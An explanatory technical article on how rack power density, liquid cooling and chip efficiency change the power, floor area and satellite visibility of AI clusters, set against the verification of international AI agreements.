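# Rack Power Density, Liquid Cooling and the Visible Size of AI Clusters

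## How compute turns into power, floor area and heat

An AI cluster is a large set of specialized chips wired together to train or run AI models. A data center is the building, or group of buildings, that supplies those chips with electricity and removes their heat. The chips sit in racks, which are steel cabinets about two meters tall. Rack power density is the power that one rack draws, in kilowatts. It has risen from about 10 kW in an ordinary data center to over 130 kW in NVIDIA's GB200 systems and about 190 to 230 kW in its Vera Rubin systems of 2026. Racks that dense need liquid cooling. They also let an operator fit the same amount of computing into a smaller room, which may change how easily an outsider can recognize the cluster in a satellite image.

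The most demanding reason for outsiders to observe AI data centers comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. A government that accepts limits on its own AI development will want evidence that its rivals are not running undeclared data centers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists satellite images as one way to find such sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing first among ten methods and cites the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which routinely uses satellite imagery to check what states report about their nuclear activities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty in which satellites help to check declared sites and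 look for undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds satellite surveillance in six.

Some specialists would rely less on satellite images. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat them as a supplement to six more robust layers of verification, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for buildings. They argue that a developer could spread one training run over many sites of 5,000 chips, with each site drawing only about 6 MW. They add that chips do more work per watt every year, so the same computing needs less and less power. This efficiency gain is independent of rack density and matters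 more than it does.

### Electricity in

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for AI work, draws up to 700 watts according to NVIDIA's data sheet. The DGX H100 is a server, meaning a self-contained computer, with eight H100s, two ordinary processors, memory and network cards. NVIDIA lists it as 356 mm high, 482 mm wide and 897 mm deep, with a weight of up to 130 kg. It draws at most about 10.2 kW. The eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW of that and the other parts for nearly half, so an estimate of a cluster's power based only on the GPUs' rating will be far too low.

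A standard server rack has 42 units of height, each 1.75 inches. A DGX H100 server takes up eight units, so five would fit in a rack if the room could power and cool them. Newer systems are sold as whole racks. The GB200 NVL72, for example, is a single liquid-cooled cabinet in which NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can act as one.

The racks stand in rows in the equipment hall, which the industry calls white space. The support space, or gray space, is next to it and holds the electrical gear, pumps and batteries. The cooling plant, which passes the building's heat to air or water, is outdoors or on the roof. The other large part is the substation, a yard or building where transformers step grid voltage down for the site.

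Electricity arrives on a high-voltage line, drops in voltage at the substation, and passes through switchgear and further transformers. It then goes through uninterruptible power supplies, which are banks of batteries with their electronics. If the grid fails, they carry the load for the short time that backup generators need to start. Power supplies in each server or rack then convert the electricity to the low voltages that chips use. Every conversion loses a little, but most of the electricity reaches the computers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) puts the computing load at up to 90% of a site's total draw.

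### Heat out

Nearly every watt that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store no energy, so the electricity they use to switch transistors becomes heat. Fans and pumps move air and water, and friction turns that motion into heat too. The light that leaves through fiber-optic cables carries negligible energy. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) calculates that a rack drawing 47 kW gives off about 160,000 British thermal units an hour, which is the same 47 kW expressed in the unit cooling engineers use.

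Designs differ in how they carry heat from the chips to the outdoors. In an air-cooled hall, fans push air through the servers, and cooling units in or beside the room remove the heat from that air. In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, liquid flows through metal plates on top of the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), which is a pump and heat exchanger, passes the heat from the racks' liquid loop to the building's water loop. Some airflow is still needed because power supplies, memory and storage also get warm. Both designs release the heat outdoors through a chiller (a refrigeration machine), a cooling tower (which evaporates water) or a dry cooler (a radiator with fans that uses neither refrigeration nor evaporation). Liquid cooling doesn't change how much heat the chips put out, but it can change which of these machines a site needs.

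### Units for power, compute and images

IT power is the electrical power that servers, storage and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and conversion losses. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centers, assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless better evidence is available. A cluster with 100 MW of IT power would then need a site built for 120 or 140 MW.

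The more familiar PUE is an average over time, so it understates a site's overhead at peak. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, but a site needs enough cooling equipment for the hottest afternoons, when that equipment works hardest. The cooling equipment visible from above is therefore sized for the peak. Epoch AI places its capacity between IT power and total facility power, because power supplies and lighting also heat the building.

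Compute needs its own unit because a 2026 chip does several times the work of a 2022 chip. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an H100 with 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. This figure excludes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Data sheets often print the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high, so one has to halve it before comparing chips. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may train a model at rather different speeds.

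Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel of a satellite image covers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the main features of a large data center become identifiable at 50 cm or better. At 50 cm, a building of 100 by 200 meters covers 200 by 400 pixels, and a fan one meter across is two pixels wide. On free images with ten-meter pixels, the same building covers only 10 by 20 pixels and the fan is too small to see. The roof hides the racks at any resolution, so an observer has to work from the outline of the building and the equipment around it.

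### Four meanings of density

"Density" is a slippery word in this field, because people use it for at least four quantities:

- kilowatts per rack, the figure in vendors' announcements;
- kilowatts per square meter of equipment hall, which also counts the aisles between the racks;
- kilowatts per square meter of building, which adds the support space;
- megawatts per hectare of site, which adds the cooling plant, substation, generators, roads and any land the owner is keeping for later.

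The last three are forms of floor power density, which is IT power divided by an area, so the number means little unless the area is specified.

An invented example shows how much power density depends on the area counted. A cluster with 10 MW of IT power, about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably, has 100 racks of 100 kW each. Each rack needs 5 square meters of floor, including aisles, so the hall covers 500 square meters and its density is 20 kW per square meter. Support space adds another 1,500 square meters. The building then covers 2,000 square meters, close to the footprint Koopmanschap and Barten give for a 10 MW facility, and its density is 5 kW per square meter. If the site covers two hectares, its density is 5 MW per hectare, or 0.5 kW per square meter.

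Now the operator replaces the racks with 50 racks of 200 kW each. Rack power density doubles, and so does the density of the hall, which needs only 250 square meters. But the pumps, batteries and switchgear still serve 10 MW. If that equipment still takes up 1,500 square meters, the building shrinks to 1,750 square meters and its density rises by 14%. If the owner also gives up the 250 square meters of land, the density of the site rises by only about 1%, so the site can look the same from orbit even though its racks are twice as dense.

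### Two ways to shrink a cluster

One identity ties these quantities together:

**area = compute / (compute per watt × watts per square meter)**

Dividing compute by compute per watt gives IT power, and dividing IT power by floor power density (watts per square meter) gives area. This works for a hall, a building or a whole site, as long as the density is measured over the same area.

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents delivers one H100-equivalent per kilowatt of IT power, and its building holds 5 kW per square meter. The cluster then needs 100 MW of IT power and 20,000 square meters of floor area. The table shows the effect of doubling each factor in turn.

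| Case | IT power, and heat from the IT equipment | Building area |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 MW | 20,000 m² |
| Twice the watts per square meter | 100 MW | 10,000 m² |
| Twice the compute per watt | 50 MW | 10,000 m² |
| Both | 50 MW | 5,000 m² |

The buildings in the two middle rows are the same size, but they need very different amounts of power and cooling. Doubling the watts per square meter halves the building, but the site still has to bring in the same power and remove the same heat, so its substation and cooling plant need the same capacity as before. Doubling the compute per watt halves the power and heat as well as the building. A new generation of hardware usually changes both factors at once, which makes it easy to credit the dense rack with savings that came from the more efficient chip.

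Scher and Thiergart cite growth in chip performance per watt of about 1.6x a year. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of compute halves roughly every 18 months, and the work of their 6 MW site with 5,000 H100s would need about 1.5 MW three years later. The largest data centers do not shrink, because their owners use the gain to add compute. But a fixed threshold in H100-equivalents corresponds to a physically smaller cluster each year.

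### One cluster in three builds

The running example from here on is a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, built in three alternative versions. The first uses air-cooled DGX H100 servers, the second uses GB200 NVL72 racks, and the third uses Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. The number of servers or racks in each version follows from the figures in NVIDIA's data sheets, halved where they include sparsity.

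| Build | Peak 8-bit performance per unit (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) | H100-equivalents per unit | Units needed | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 (server) | 16 | 8 | 12,500 | 100,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 (rack) | 360 | 182 | 550 | 39,600 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (rack) | 1,260 | 637 | 157 | 11,300 |

On a first estimate, the power needed for the same nominal compute falls from roughly 130 MW to 70 MW and then to 30 MW across the three builds. The 12,500 servers draw up to 127.5 MW. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI training and inference* puts the expected power of a GB200 rack at about 120 kW, which makes 66 MW for 550 racks, or a little over 70 MW at 130 kW each. For the third build, NVIDIA's planning figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW installation implies about 28 MW. These figures are not fully comparable, because the first is a maximum rating for servers alone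 and the last comes from a vendor's design for a whole installation.

Comparing the builds on 8-bit performance favors the third. A Rubin GPU equals almost nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but only about four in the 16-bit arithmetic that some training still uses. The third build would need about 340 racks to match the others on 16-bit performance and, by the same planning figure, would draw about 62 MW.

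An observer has to work the other way, estimating power from visible equipment and then compute from power. The second step depends on the chip generation, which cameras can't see. At the first build's efficiency, 100 MW of IT power supports about 70,000 H100-equivalents, if networking and storage add 14% to server power, as Epoch AI assumes. NVIDIA's 100 MW Vera Rubin design provides about 350,000, so a wrong guess about the hardware generation can put the compute estimate off by a factor of five even when the power estimate is right. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site holds, it infers them from estimates of what the owner had bought by about three months before the site opened.

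## How racks went from about 10 kW to over 200 kW

Most data centers still run racks that ordinary fans can cool. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators for the most common rack density in their data center. The answers averaged just over 11 kW, up from 9 kW a year earlier, but a few new sites with typical racks above 30 kW account for most of that rise. Without them the average is 7.8 kW. The most common answer was 4 to 5 kW, and 76% of operators had no racks of 30 kW or more in their data center.

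Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* cites a much higher average from AFCOM, an association of data center professionals: 27 kW in 2026, up from 16 kW in 2025. The two groups survey different operators, and Uptime counts each respondent's data center once, so a small corporate server room affects its average as much as a huge AI campus. Neither average is a good guide to AI clusters, whose racks are far denser.

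### Why air runs out

A stream of air or water carries heat away at a rate that follows from a simple formula:

**heat carried = density × specific heat × flow × temperature rise**

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius, and flow is the volume that passes each second. Air has a density of about 1.2 kg per cubic meter and a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree, so a cubic meter of air absorbs only about 1,200 joules for each degree it warms.

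NVIDIA's design guide for H100 clusters (2023) asks for at least 4.445 cubic meters of air a minute per kilowatt. By the formula, air flowing at that rate warms by about 11°C as it passes through the servers. The table shows how fast the air would move in three racks at the same rate per kilowatt, if it crossed the whole front of a rack 0.6 meters wide and two meters tall.

| Rack power | Air needed | Average speed through the rack front |
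|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0.74 m³ per second | 0.6 m per second |
| 40 kW | 3.0 m³ per second | 2.5 m per second |
| 130 kW | 9.6 m³ per second | 8.0 m per second |

Eight meters per second is a fresh breeze, and the air would move faster inside the rack because components block much of the opening. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the flow through the same passages, so pushing enough air for 130 kW through a rack built for 40 kW would take more than 30 times the fan power. The fans are already loud at 40 kW. NVIDIA lists a sound power of 97 decibels for one DGX H100 server, and a full rack holds four.

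A rack needs less airflow if the air is allowed to warm more as it passes through. With a rise of 20°C, a 130 kW rack needs 5.4 cubic meters per second. But the air reaching the components at the back of each server is then 20°C warmer than the air at the front, and those components have their own temperature limits. Colder supply air would compensate for this but would require more refrigeration.

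Air cooling also needs room at the chip itself, because air absorbs heat slowly from a surface and a powerful chip therefore needs a tall heat sink with many fins. A DGX H100 server uses eight units of rack height for eight GPUs. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a Vera Rubin tray that fits four GPUs into one unit. Each of those GPUs draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 700 for an H100.

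Water avoids both problems. A cubic meter of water absorbs about 4.2 million joules per degree Celsius, about 3,500 times as much as air. If the water warms by 10°C, a 130 kW rack needs only 3.1 liters per second, which a pipe five centimeters across can carry at a moderate 1.6 meters per second. Operators often mix in glycol, which slightly lowers the heat capacity and raises the required flow by a similar proportion.

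### Why designers want the chips close together

If heat were the only concern, operators could spread the servers out. NVIDIA's H100 guide allows a group of 32 DGX H100 servers to fill eight racks at 40.8 kW each, 16 at 20.4 kW or 32 at 10.2 kW. The group draws 326.4 kW in every case, so an operator who is short of cooling in one spot can use more floor space instead.

Designers pack chips together because the chips have to exchange data. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across many GPUs that pass intermediate results back and forth. NVIDIA's fastest link for this is NVLink. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, a Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 terabytes per second, about a seventh as much, to the network outside the rack. GPUs that share NVLink can therefore work almost as one machine.

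NVLink connects eight GPUs in the DGX H100 and 72 in the GB200 rack. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists 18 trays of four GPUs each and nine trays of NVLink switches, all of which plug into cable cartridges at the back of the rack.

Those cables are copper, which can carry signals at such speeds only over short distances. Chu and colleagues explain the losses for circuit boards, where they are worst. At high frequency the current crowds toward the surface of the conductor, so it meets more resistance, and the surrounding insulation absorbs part of the signal as heat. Both losses grow with frequency and length, so each faster generation of links shortens the distance that copper cables can cover.

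Optical fiber reaches much farther than copper, but it needs a transceiver at each end, which costs money and draws power. NVIDIA does use fiber for the network between servers, where the H100 guide allows up to 50 meters from a server to its first switch and up to 500 meters between switches. Those limits keep a cluster reasonably compact, but the much tighter packing of 72 GPUs in one cabinet is a consequence of using copper for NVLink.

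### From the cold plate to the building loop

In direct-to-chip cooling, heat passes from the chip through a metal lid into the cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that carry liquid. Narrower channels give the liquid more surface to draw heat from. Chu and colleagues report that for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA reduced the channel spacing from 150 to 100 micrometers and put liquid metal between the lid and the plate because it conducts heat better than ordinary paste.

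The liquid enters each tray at the back through a quick disconnect, a coupling that seals when someone pulls the tray out. A manifold, a pipe with many branches, divides the flow among the cold plates and collects it again. The warmed liquid leaves through a second coupling, joins the flow from the other trays in the rack's own manifold, and runs to the CDU. There it transfers its heat through thin metal walls to the building's water loop, then returns to the racks.

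The two loops are kept separate because channels this narrow clog easily. The racks need clean, filtered liquid, and the building loop may run through hundreds of meters of ordinary pipe. Separation also means that a leak in the hall drains only the smaller loop.

A CDU can sit inside a rack or stand in the row and serve several racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's package of designs and equipment, offers both, as well as a liquid-to-air sidecar, a cabinet of radiators and fans that releases a rack's heat into the room. An operator can use the sidecar to run liquid-cooled racks in a building that has only air cooling, so their presence does not prove that the building has a water loop for them.

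GB200 and GB300 systems still need substantial air cooling. According to Chu and colleagues, liquid removes 85% of the heat from their compute trays and air removes the other 15%. If the whole rack has the same split, a 132 kW GB200 rack releases about 20 kW into the room, nearly twice the load of the average rack in Uptime's survey. In Vera Rubin, cold plates also cover the network cards, storage drives and power circuits at the front of the tray, so liquid removes all of the tray's heat, and NVIDIA has taken out the fans.

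Vera Rubin can be cooled with liquid supplied at up to 45°C, which matters mainly for the outdoor cooling plant. Liquid supplied at that temperature leaves the racks at around 55°C if it warms by 10°C passing through them.

### Rack power by generation

Vendors do not always publish a single power figure for a rack, so some figures in the table below come from companies that make the surrounding equipment. Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, has published reference designs for halls with up to 132 kW per GB200 rack and up to 142 kW per GB300 rack. NVIDIA's component list is consistent with the GB200 figure. A GB200 rack has eight power shelves that can deliver 33 kW each, or 264 kW in total. This is twice 132 kW, so the rack could keep running on half of its shelves. Treating the shelves' combined capacity as the rack's consumption would double the estimate.

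NVIDIA's data sheet for Vera Rubin doesn't list rack power, but Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kW per rack. Chu and colleagues report two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per GPU, and say the higher one raises rack power by 20%. If Supermicro's figure is for the higher setting, a rack at the lower one would draw about 189 kW. The GPUs account for nearly all of the difference, since 72 GPUs drawing 500 watts more each add 36 kW.

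| System | GPUs per rack | Power per rack | Main cooling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rack, 2026 | usually none | 4–5 kW most common, 11 kW average | Air | Donnellan and colleagues |
| DGX H100, four servers | 32 | 40.8 kW | Air | NVIDIA |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | up to 132 kW | Liquid and air | Schneider Electric |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | up to 142 kW | Liquid and air | Schneider Electric |
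| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | about 190–230 kW | Liquid | Supermicro; Chu and colleagues |

The range for Vera Rubin covers one product whose power limit is set in software. Operators can choose any limit up to 2,300 watts per GPU, and Chu and colleagues say that several large operators run their GPUs below the maximum to get more work per watt. The extra 20% of power at the top setting raises performance by much less than 20%.

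The higher power does not make the rack larger. NVIDIA says GB300 and Vera Rubin racks have the same footprint, so an owner with enough power and cooling could replace one with the other in the same floor position.

Other chip makers also now design around the rack as the basic unit. Chu and colleagues name AMD's Helios racks, Amazon's Trainium 3 systems and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) as NVIDIA's competition. When Google announced its Ironwood TPU in 2025, it said a pod of 9,216 chips draws nearly 10 MW, which is about 70 kW per rack at 64 chips per rack. Google uses copper inside the rack and optical links between racks, so it can join thousands of chips in one fast network at about half the power per rack of GB200. AMD's Helios holds 72 GPUs, like NVIDIA's racks, but its cabinet is twice the usual width, so its power per rack would not be directly comparable. Firm power figures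 for Helios and the Trainium 3 racks are harder to find.

### Recent chips in an air-cooled rack

NVIDIA also sells the GPU generation used in GB300 in a far less dense form, so the rise in the table doesn't mean that newer chips require denser racks. The DGX B300 is an air-cooled server with eight of these GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the B300 puts four servers in a standard rack, which then draws about 56 kW. At the airflow NVIDIA recommended for the H100, that rack needs about 4.1 cubic meters of air per second, which is a lot but evidently still practical.

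Power per GPU is similar in the two kinds of rack, at about 1.75 kW in the DGX B300 rack and just under 2 kW in a 142 kW GB300 rack, which also powers the NVLink switches. An operator with 10,000 GPUs would fill 313 racks of the first kind or 139 of the second, and would need between 17 and 20 MW either way. NVIDIA says that data centers with less power or cooling may have to put fewer servers in each rack. With one server per rack, the density is 14 kW, which is within the 10 to 14 kW range that 14% of operators in Uptime's survey reported as typical of their site.

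The operator gives up the large NVLink group, since the DGX B300 links eight GPUs at full speed and the GB300 rack links 72. The larger group matters a great deal for some very large models and much less for work that fits within one server. Rack density is therefore a design choice that the chip influences but doesn't determine. An air-cooled hall may contain chips from 2025, so an observer who took air cooling as a sign of old hardware could badly underestimate the compute inside.

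The choice may be narrowing, however. NVIDIA offered a version of GB200 that spread the 72 GPUs over two racks, for customers whose buildings could not support more than 100 kW per rack. Chu and colleagues say that Vera Rubin has no such version. Rubin GPUs also come in eight-GPU servers, but Supermicro cools its model with liquid and fits up to nine servers, or 72 GPUs, in a rack.

### The 600 kW rack

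In March 2025 NVIDIA showed a mockup of a rack called Kyber, which was to draw up to 600 kW and ship in the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). It would hold 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. NVIDIA was then counting each piece of silicon as a GPU, with four to a package, so the rack would have 144 packages.

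Such a rack needs a different electrical supply. Today's racks distribute power internally at 54 volts, which NVIDIA says begins to reach physical limits above 200 kW. At that voltage, a 227 kW rack has to carry about 4,200 amperes, and a 600 kW rack would have to carry about 11,000. The copper bars would become very heavy, and at one megawatt the power shelves could take up 64 units of height, more than a whole standard rack. NVIDIA's solution is to supply Kyber with direct current at 800 volts, which reduces the current for 600 kW to 750 amperes. In the 2025 exhibit, the conversion equipment stood in a separate sidecar cabinet, so Kyber's figure of 600 kW per rack does not account for the floor space that cabinet takes up.

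SemiAnalysis has since reported that Kyber is delayed by more than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). The reported cause is the circuit board that connects the compute trays to the switches, which has 78 layers, measures almost a square meter, and replaces more than 20,000 cables. NVIDIA also reportedly dropped a stopgap that joined two current racks back to back, after its largest customers objected. It had already replaced the four-chip Rubin Ultra package with a two-chip one, which halves the compute per package. A Kyber rack of 144 of these smaller packages might draw closer to 300 kW than 600 kW, but NVIDIA gave no new power figure when it showed the revised rack in March 2026.

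NVIDIA responded to the report by saying, "Our roadmap is intact." In its November 2026 results, it again described the roadmap as on track and said that Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a generation called Feynman for 2028. All of this could be true even if Kyber is late, because NVIDIA could sell Rubin Ultra chips in the present rack design. As of late 2026, NVIDIA racks in actual use reach about 230 kW, and the 600 kW figure comes from an old plan for a rack that has not shipped.

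### Network and storage racks

A cluster also has racks of switches, storage and management servers, which are much less dense. NVIDIA's H100 design has two of these racks for every eight racks that hold 32 H100 servers. A full installation of 127 H100 servers has a peak load of 1,442 kW, 90% of it from those servers. The other equipment averages about 18 kW per rack. The average across all 40 racks is 36 kW, compared with 40.8 kW for a full rack of H100 servers.

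The gap widens as the compute racks get denser. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for GB200 specifies 1.2 MW for a unit of eight compute racks and their supporting equipment. The compute racks draw 132 kW each, or 1,056 kW in total, which leaves 144 kW for the supporting equipment. If that equipment still averaged 18 kW per rack, it would fill another eight racks, and the whole unit would average 75 kW per rack. So a cluster's average rack density can be little more than half the figure the vendor announces.

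The ratio of 1.2 MW to 1,056 kW is 1.14, the same as Epoch AI's allowance for networking and storage. NVIDIA's H100 design gives a ratio of 1.11. The two designs suggest the allowance is about right, though a site with unusually large storage would need more.

### Chips, racks and megawatts in the three builds

These figures allow a better estimate for the running example of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table is based on the earlier GPU counts, with four DGX H100 servers in each rack. IT power is 1.14 times the power of the compute racks.

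| Build | GPUs | Compute racks | Power per compute rack | All compute racks | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 100,000 | 3,125 | 40.8 kW | 127.5 MW | 145 MW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 39,600 | 550 | 132 kW | 72.6 MW | 83 MW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 11,300 | 157 | 190–227 kW | 30–36 MW | 34–41 MW |

The results are higher than the first estimates of 130, 70 and 30 MW, mainly because this calculation treats networking and storage the same way for every build. They also narrow the gap between the oldest and newest hardware, with Vera Rubin providing about four times the DGX H100's 8-bit compute per watt of IT power, rather than five.

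From the first build to the third, the number of compute racks falls by a factor of 20. Denser racks account for a factor of about five, because each draws 190 to 227 kW instead of 40.8 kW. More compute per watt accounts for the remaining factor of about four. If the operator put the Vera Rubin chips in racks a fifth as dense, the cluster would fill about 800 racks and still need roughly 34 to 41 MW.

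Network and storage racks reduce the floor space that denser compute racks save in the hall. If they stayed at 18 kW each, the third build would need between 230 and 270 of them, more than its 157 compute racks, and the cluster would average about 90 kW per rack. Newer, denser switch racks would reduce the number needed.

A Vera Rubin rack draws 1.4 to 1.7 times as much power as a GB200 rack. It does 3.5 times as much 8-bit work but only 1.6 times as much 16-bit work, so it would be hardly more efficient for a developer who trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic. Matching the GB200 cluster's 16-bit performance would take about 340 Vera Rubin racks, which would draw 74 to 89 MW of IT power, compared with 83 MW for the GB200 racks.

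Supermicro's package provides a check on the third build. It allots 5 MW to 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or 16 racks. At that rate, 157 racks would need about 49 MW, well above the 34 to 41 MW in the table. The 16 racks draw at most 3.6 MW, so at least 1.4 MW must be for something else. Supermicro does not break the figure down, but its package includes networking, storage, CDUs and cooling towers. Adding 14% for networking and storage brings the 3.6 MW to 4.1 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.2 brings that to about 5 MW. Most likely, Supermicro gives the power of the whole facility with every rack at its highest setting, while the table gives only IT power.

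NVIDIA's planning figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 MW, by contrast, leaves 180 kW for each rack of 72, even with nothing set aside for switches, storage or cooling. That is less than the rack draws at its lower default setting. NVIDIA gives the figure for a configuration called MaxLPS. An operator can fit that many GPUs only by holding them below their default power or relying on the racks not all reaching their peak together. By Supermicro's rule, the same 100 MW would hold about 23,000 GPUs. An observer who correctly identified both the site's capacity and its chips could therefore still estimate anywhere from 200,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how the owner had planned the power.

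## Floor area of the hall, the building and the site

Replacing 3,125 compute racks with 157 frees a lot of floor space, but how much smaller the building gets depends on how much of it the racks took up. Some of the best public evidence on this comes from reference designs, which are data center plans that equipment makers publish for customers to adapt. A few list the floor area of each hall.

### Two halls in one facility

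Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100* describes a facility with both an older and a newer kind of equipment hall. The retrofit hall is entirely air-cooled and has 80 ordinary racks of 12 kW, 24 AI racks of 40 kW and six network racks of 15 kW. The new hall has 16 liquid-cooled AI racks of 73 kW and 16 air-cooled network racks of 40 kW.

| | Retrofit hall | New hall |
|---|---|---|
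| IT power | 2,010 kW | 1,808 kW |
| Floor area | 415 m² (4,467 sq ft) | 159 m² (1,711 sq ft) |
| Racks | 110 | 32 |
| Average power per rack | 18.3 kW | 56.5 kW |
| Floor area per rack, with aisles | 3.8 m² | 5.0 m² |
| Floor power density of the hall | 4.8 kW/m² | 11.4 kW/m² |

The average rack in the new hall draws 3.1 times as much power, but power per square meter of hall is only 2.4 times as high, because each rack takes up about 30% more floor. Part of the extra floor goes to aisles. Rows of racks stand back to back and blow warm air into a shared hot aisle, which has to be wide enough for the airflow. The hot aisle is 1.2 meters wide between the 12 kW racks and 1.8 meters wide in the new hall. The 40 kW AI racks in the retrofit hall need a hot aisle 2.4 meters wide.

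Fan walls, which are banks of fans and cooling coils at the edge of the room, also take up floor space. The retrofit hall has six for its 110 racks, and the new hall has four for 32. The new hall's AI racks use liquid cooling, but its network racks still release 640 kW into the air. The new hall's three CDUs stand in a service hallway that isn't counted in its 159 square meters, so the comparison slightly understates the floor area the new hall needs.

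Denser racks free up floor in an existing hall without making the hall smaller. Schneider Electric offers two other versions of the retrofit hall, in which eight liquid-cooled racks of 73 kW and eight network racks replace the air-cooled AI cluster. According to its guide to these designs, the air-cooled cluster takes up more floor than the liquid-cooled ones. But the hall measures 415 square meters in all three versions, and the liquid-cooled versions hold slightly less IT power, at 1,864 kW, so the floor saved is left empty.

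The design's closing summary incorrectly lists the new hall at 522 square feet instead of 1,711. Dividing 1,711 by 3.28, the number of feet in a meter, gives 522, so somebody probably converted the area as if it were a length. A 522-square-foot hall would leave only 1.5 square meters per rack, with hardly any room for aisles, and its power density would be an implausible 37 kW per square meter.

### How much of the building can shrink

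Together the two halls cover 574 square meters. Schneider Electric gives the design's overall space as 32,920 square feet, or about 3,060 square meters, so the halls account for about 19% of it. Shrinking the halls alone could not reduce the total by more than that.

The same reasoning works for any building in which only one part shrinks. Let h be the hall's share of the building, and let k be the factor by which the hall's floor power density rises. If the IT power and everything outside the hall stay the same, then:

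**new area / old area = 1 − h + h/k**

However large k becomes, the new area cannot fall below 1 − h. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. With a hall share of 19%, doubling the hall's density saves about 9% of the total area, and a tenfold increase saves 17%. Rebuilding the retrofit hall at the density of the new one would save about 240 square meters, or 8% of the facility.

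The limit applies only to gains in watts per square meter, because more compute per watt shrinks the support space too.

The 19% is uncertain because Schneider Electric does not define "overall space". The chillers stand outdoors, and if the overall space includes the yard around them, the halls take up a larger share of the building itself. If a third of the space were outdoors, that share would be 28%. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 99*, a version of the same facility for European voltages, gives 3,060 square meters, so the total is at least not another conversion error.

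Two older Schneider Electric designs have larger halls relative to the whole. *Reference Design 101* (2016) is a plan for a large internet company, with 56 MW in two buildings. *Reference Design 65* (2018) is a 5.2 MW facility for a company that rents out space.

| Design | Power per rack | Hall share of overall space | Hall area per MW of IT power | Other area per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
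| Reference Design 101 | 10 kW | 39% | 385 m² | 595 m² |
| Reference Design 65 | 6 kW | 40% | 610 m² | 910 m² |
| Reference Design 100 | 12–73 kW | 19% | 150 m² | 650 m² |

The hall area per megawatt is much smaller in the newest design, but the area outside the hall per megawatt is about the same and seems to depend more on how much backup the owner wants. Reference Design 101 has one generator for each room and keeps the batteries inside the racks, on the assumption that software will move the work elsewhere if a room fails. Reference Design 65 brings power to every rack by two separate paths, with central battery systems. Reference Design 100 has three 2.5 MW power systems for its 3.8 MW of IT equipment, so any two can carry the load. It also has a duplicated supply for the chillers.

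### Halls for GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin

The AI racks in Reference Design 100 draw little more than half as much power as a GB200 rack. Racks in newer designs draw more. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025), or Reference Design 110, puts three clusters of 1,152 GPUs in a single hall. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* (2025), or Reference Design 111, has the same load under American electrical standards. The public summaries give no floor area, but the number of racks allows an estimate.

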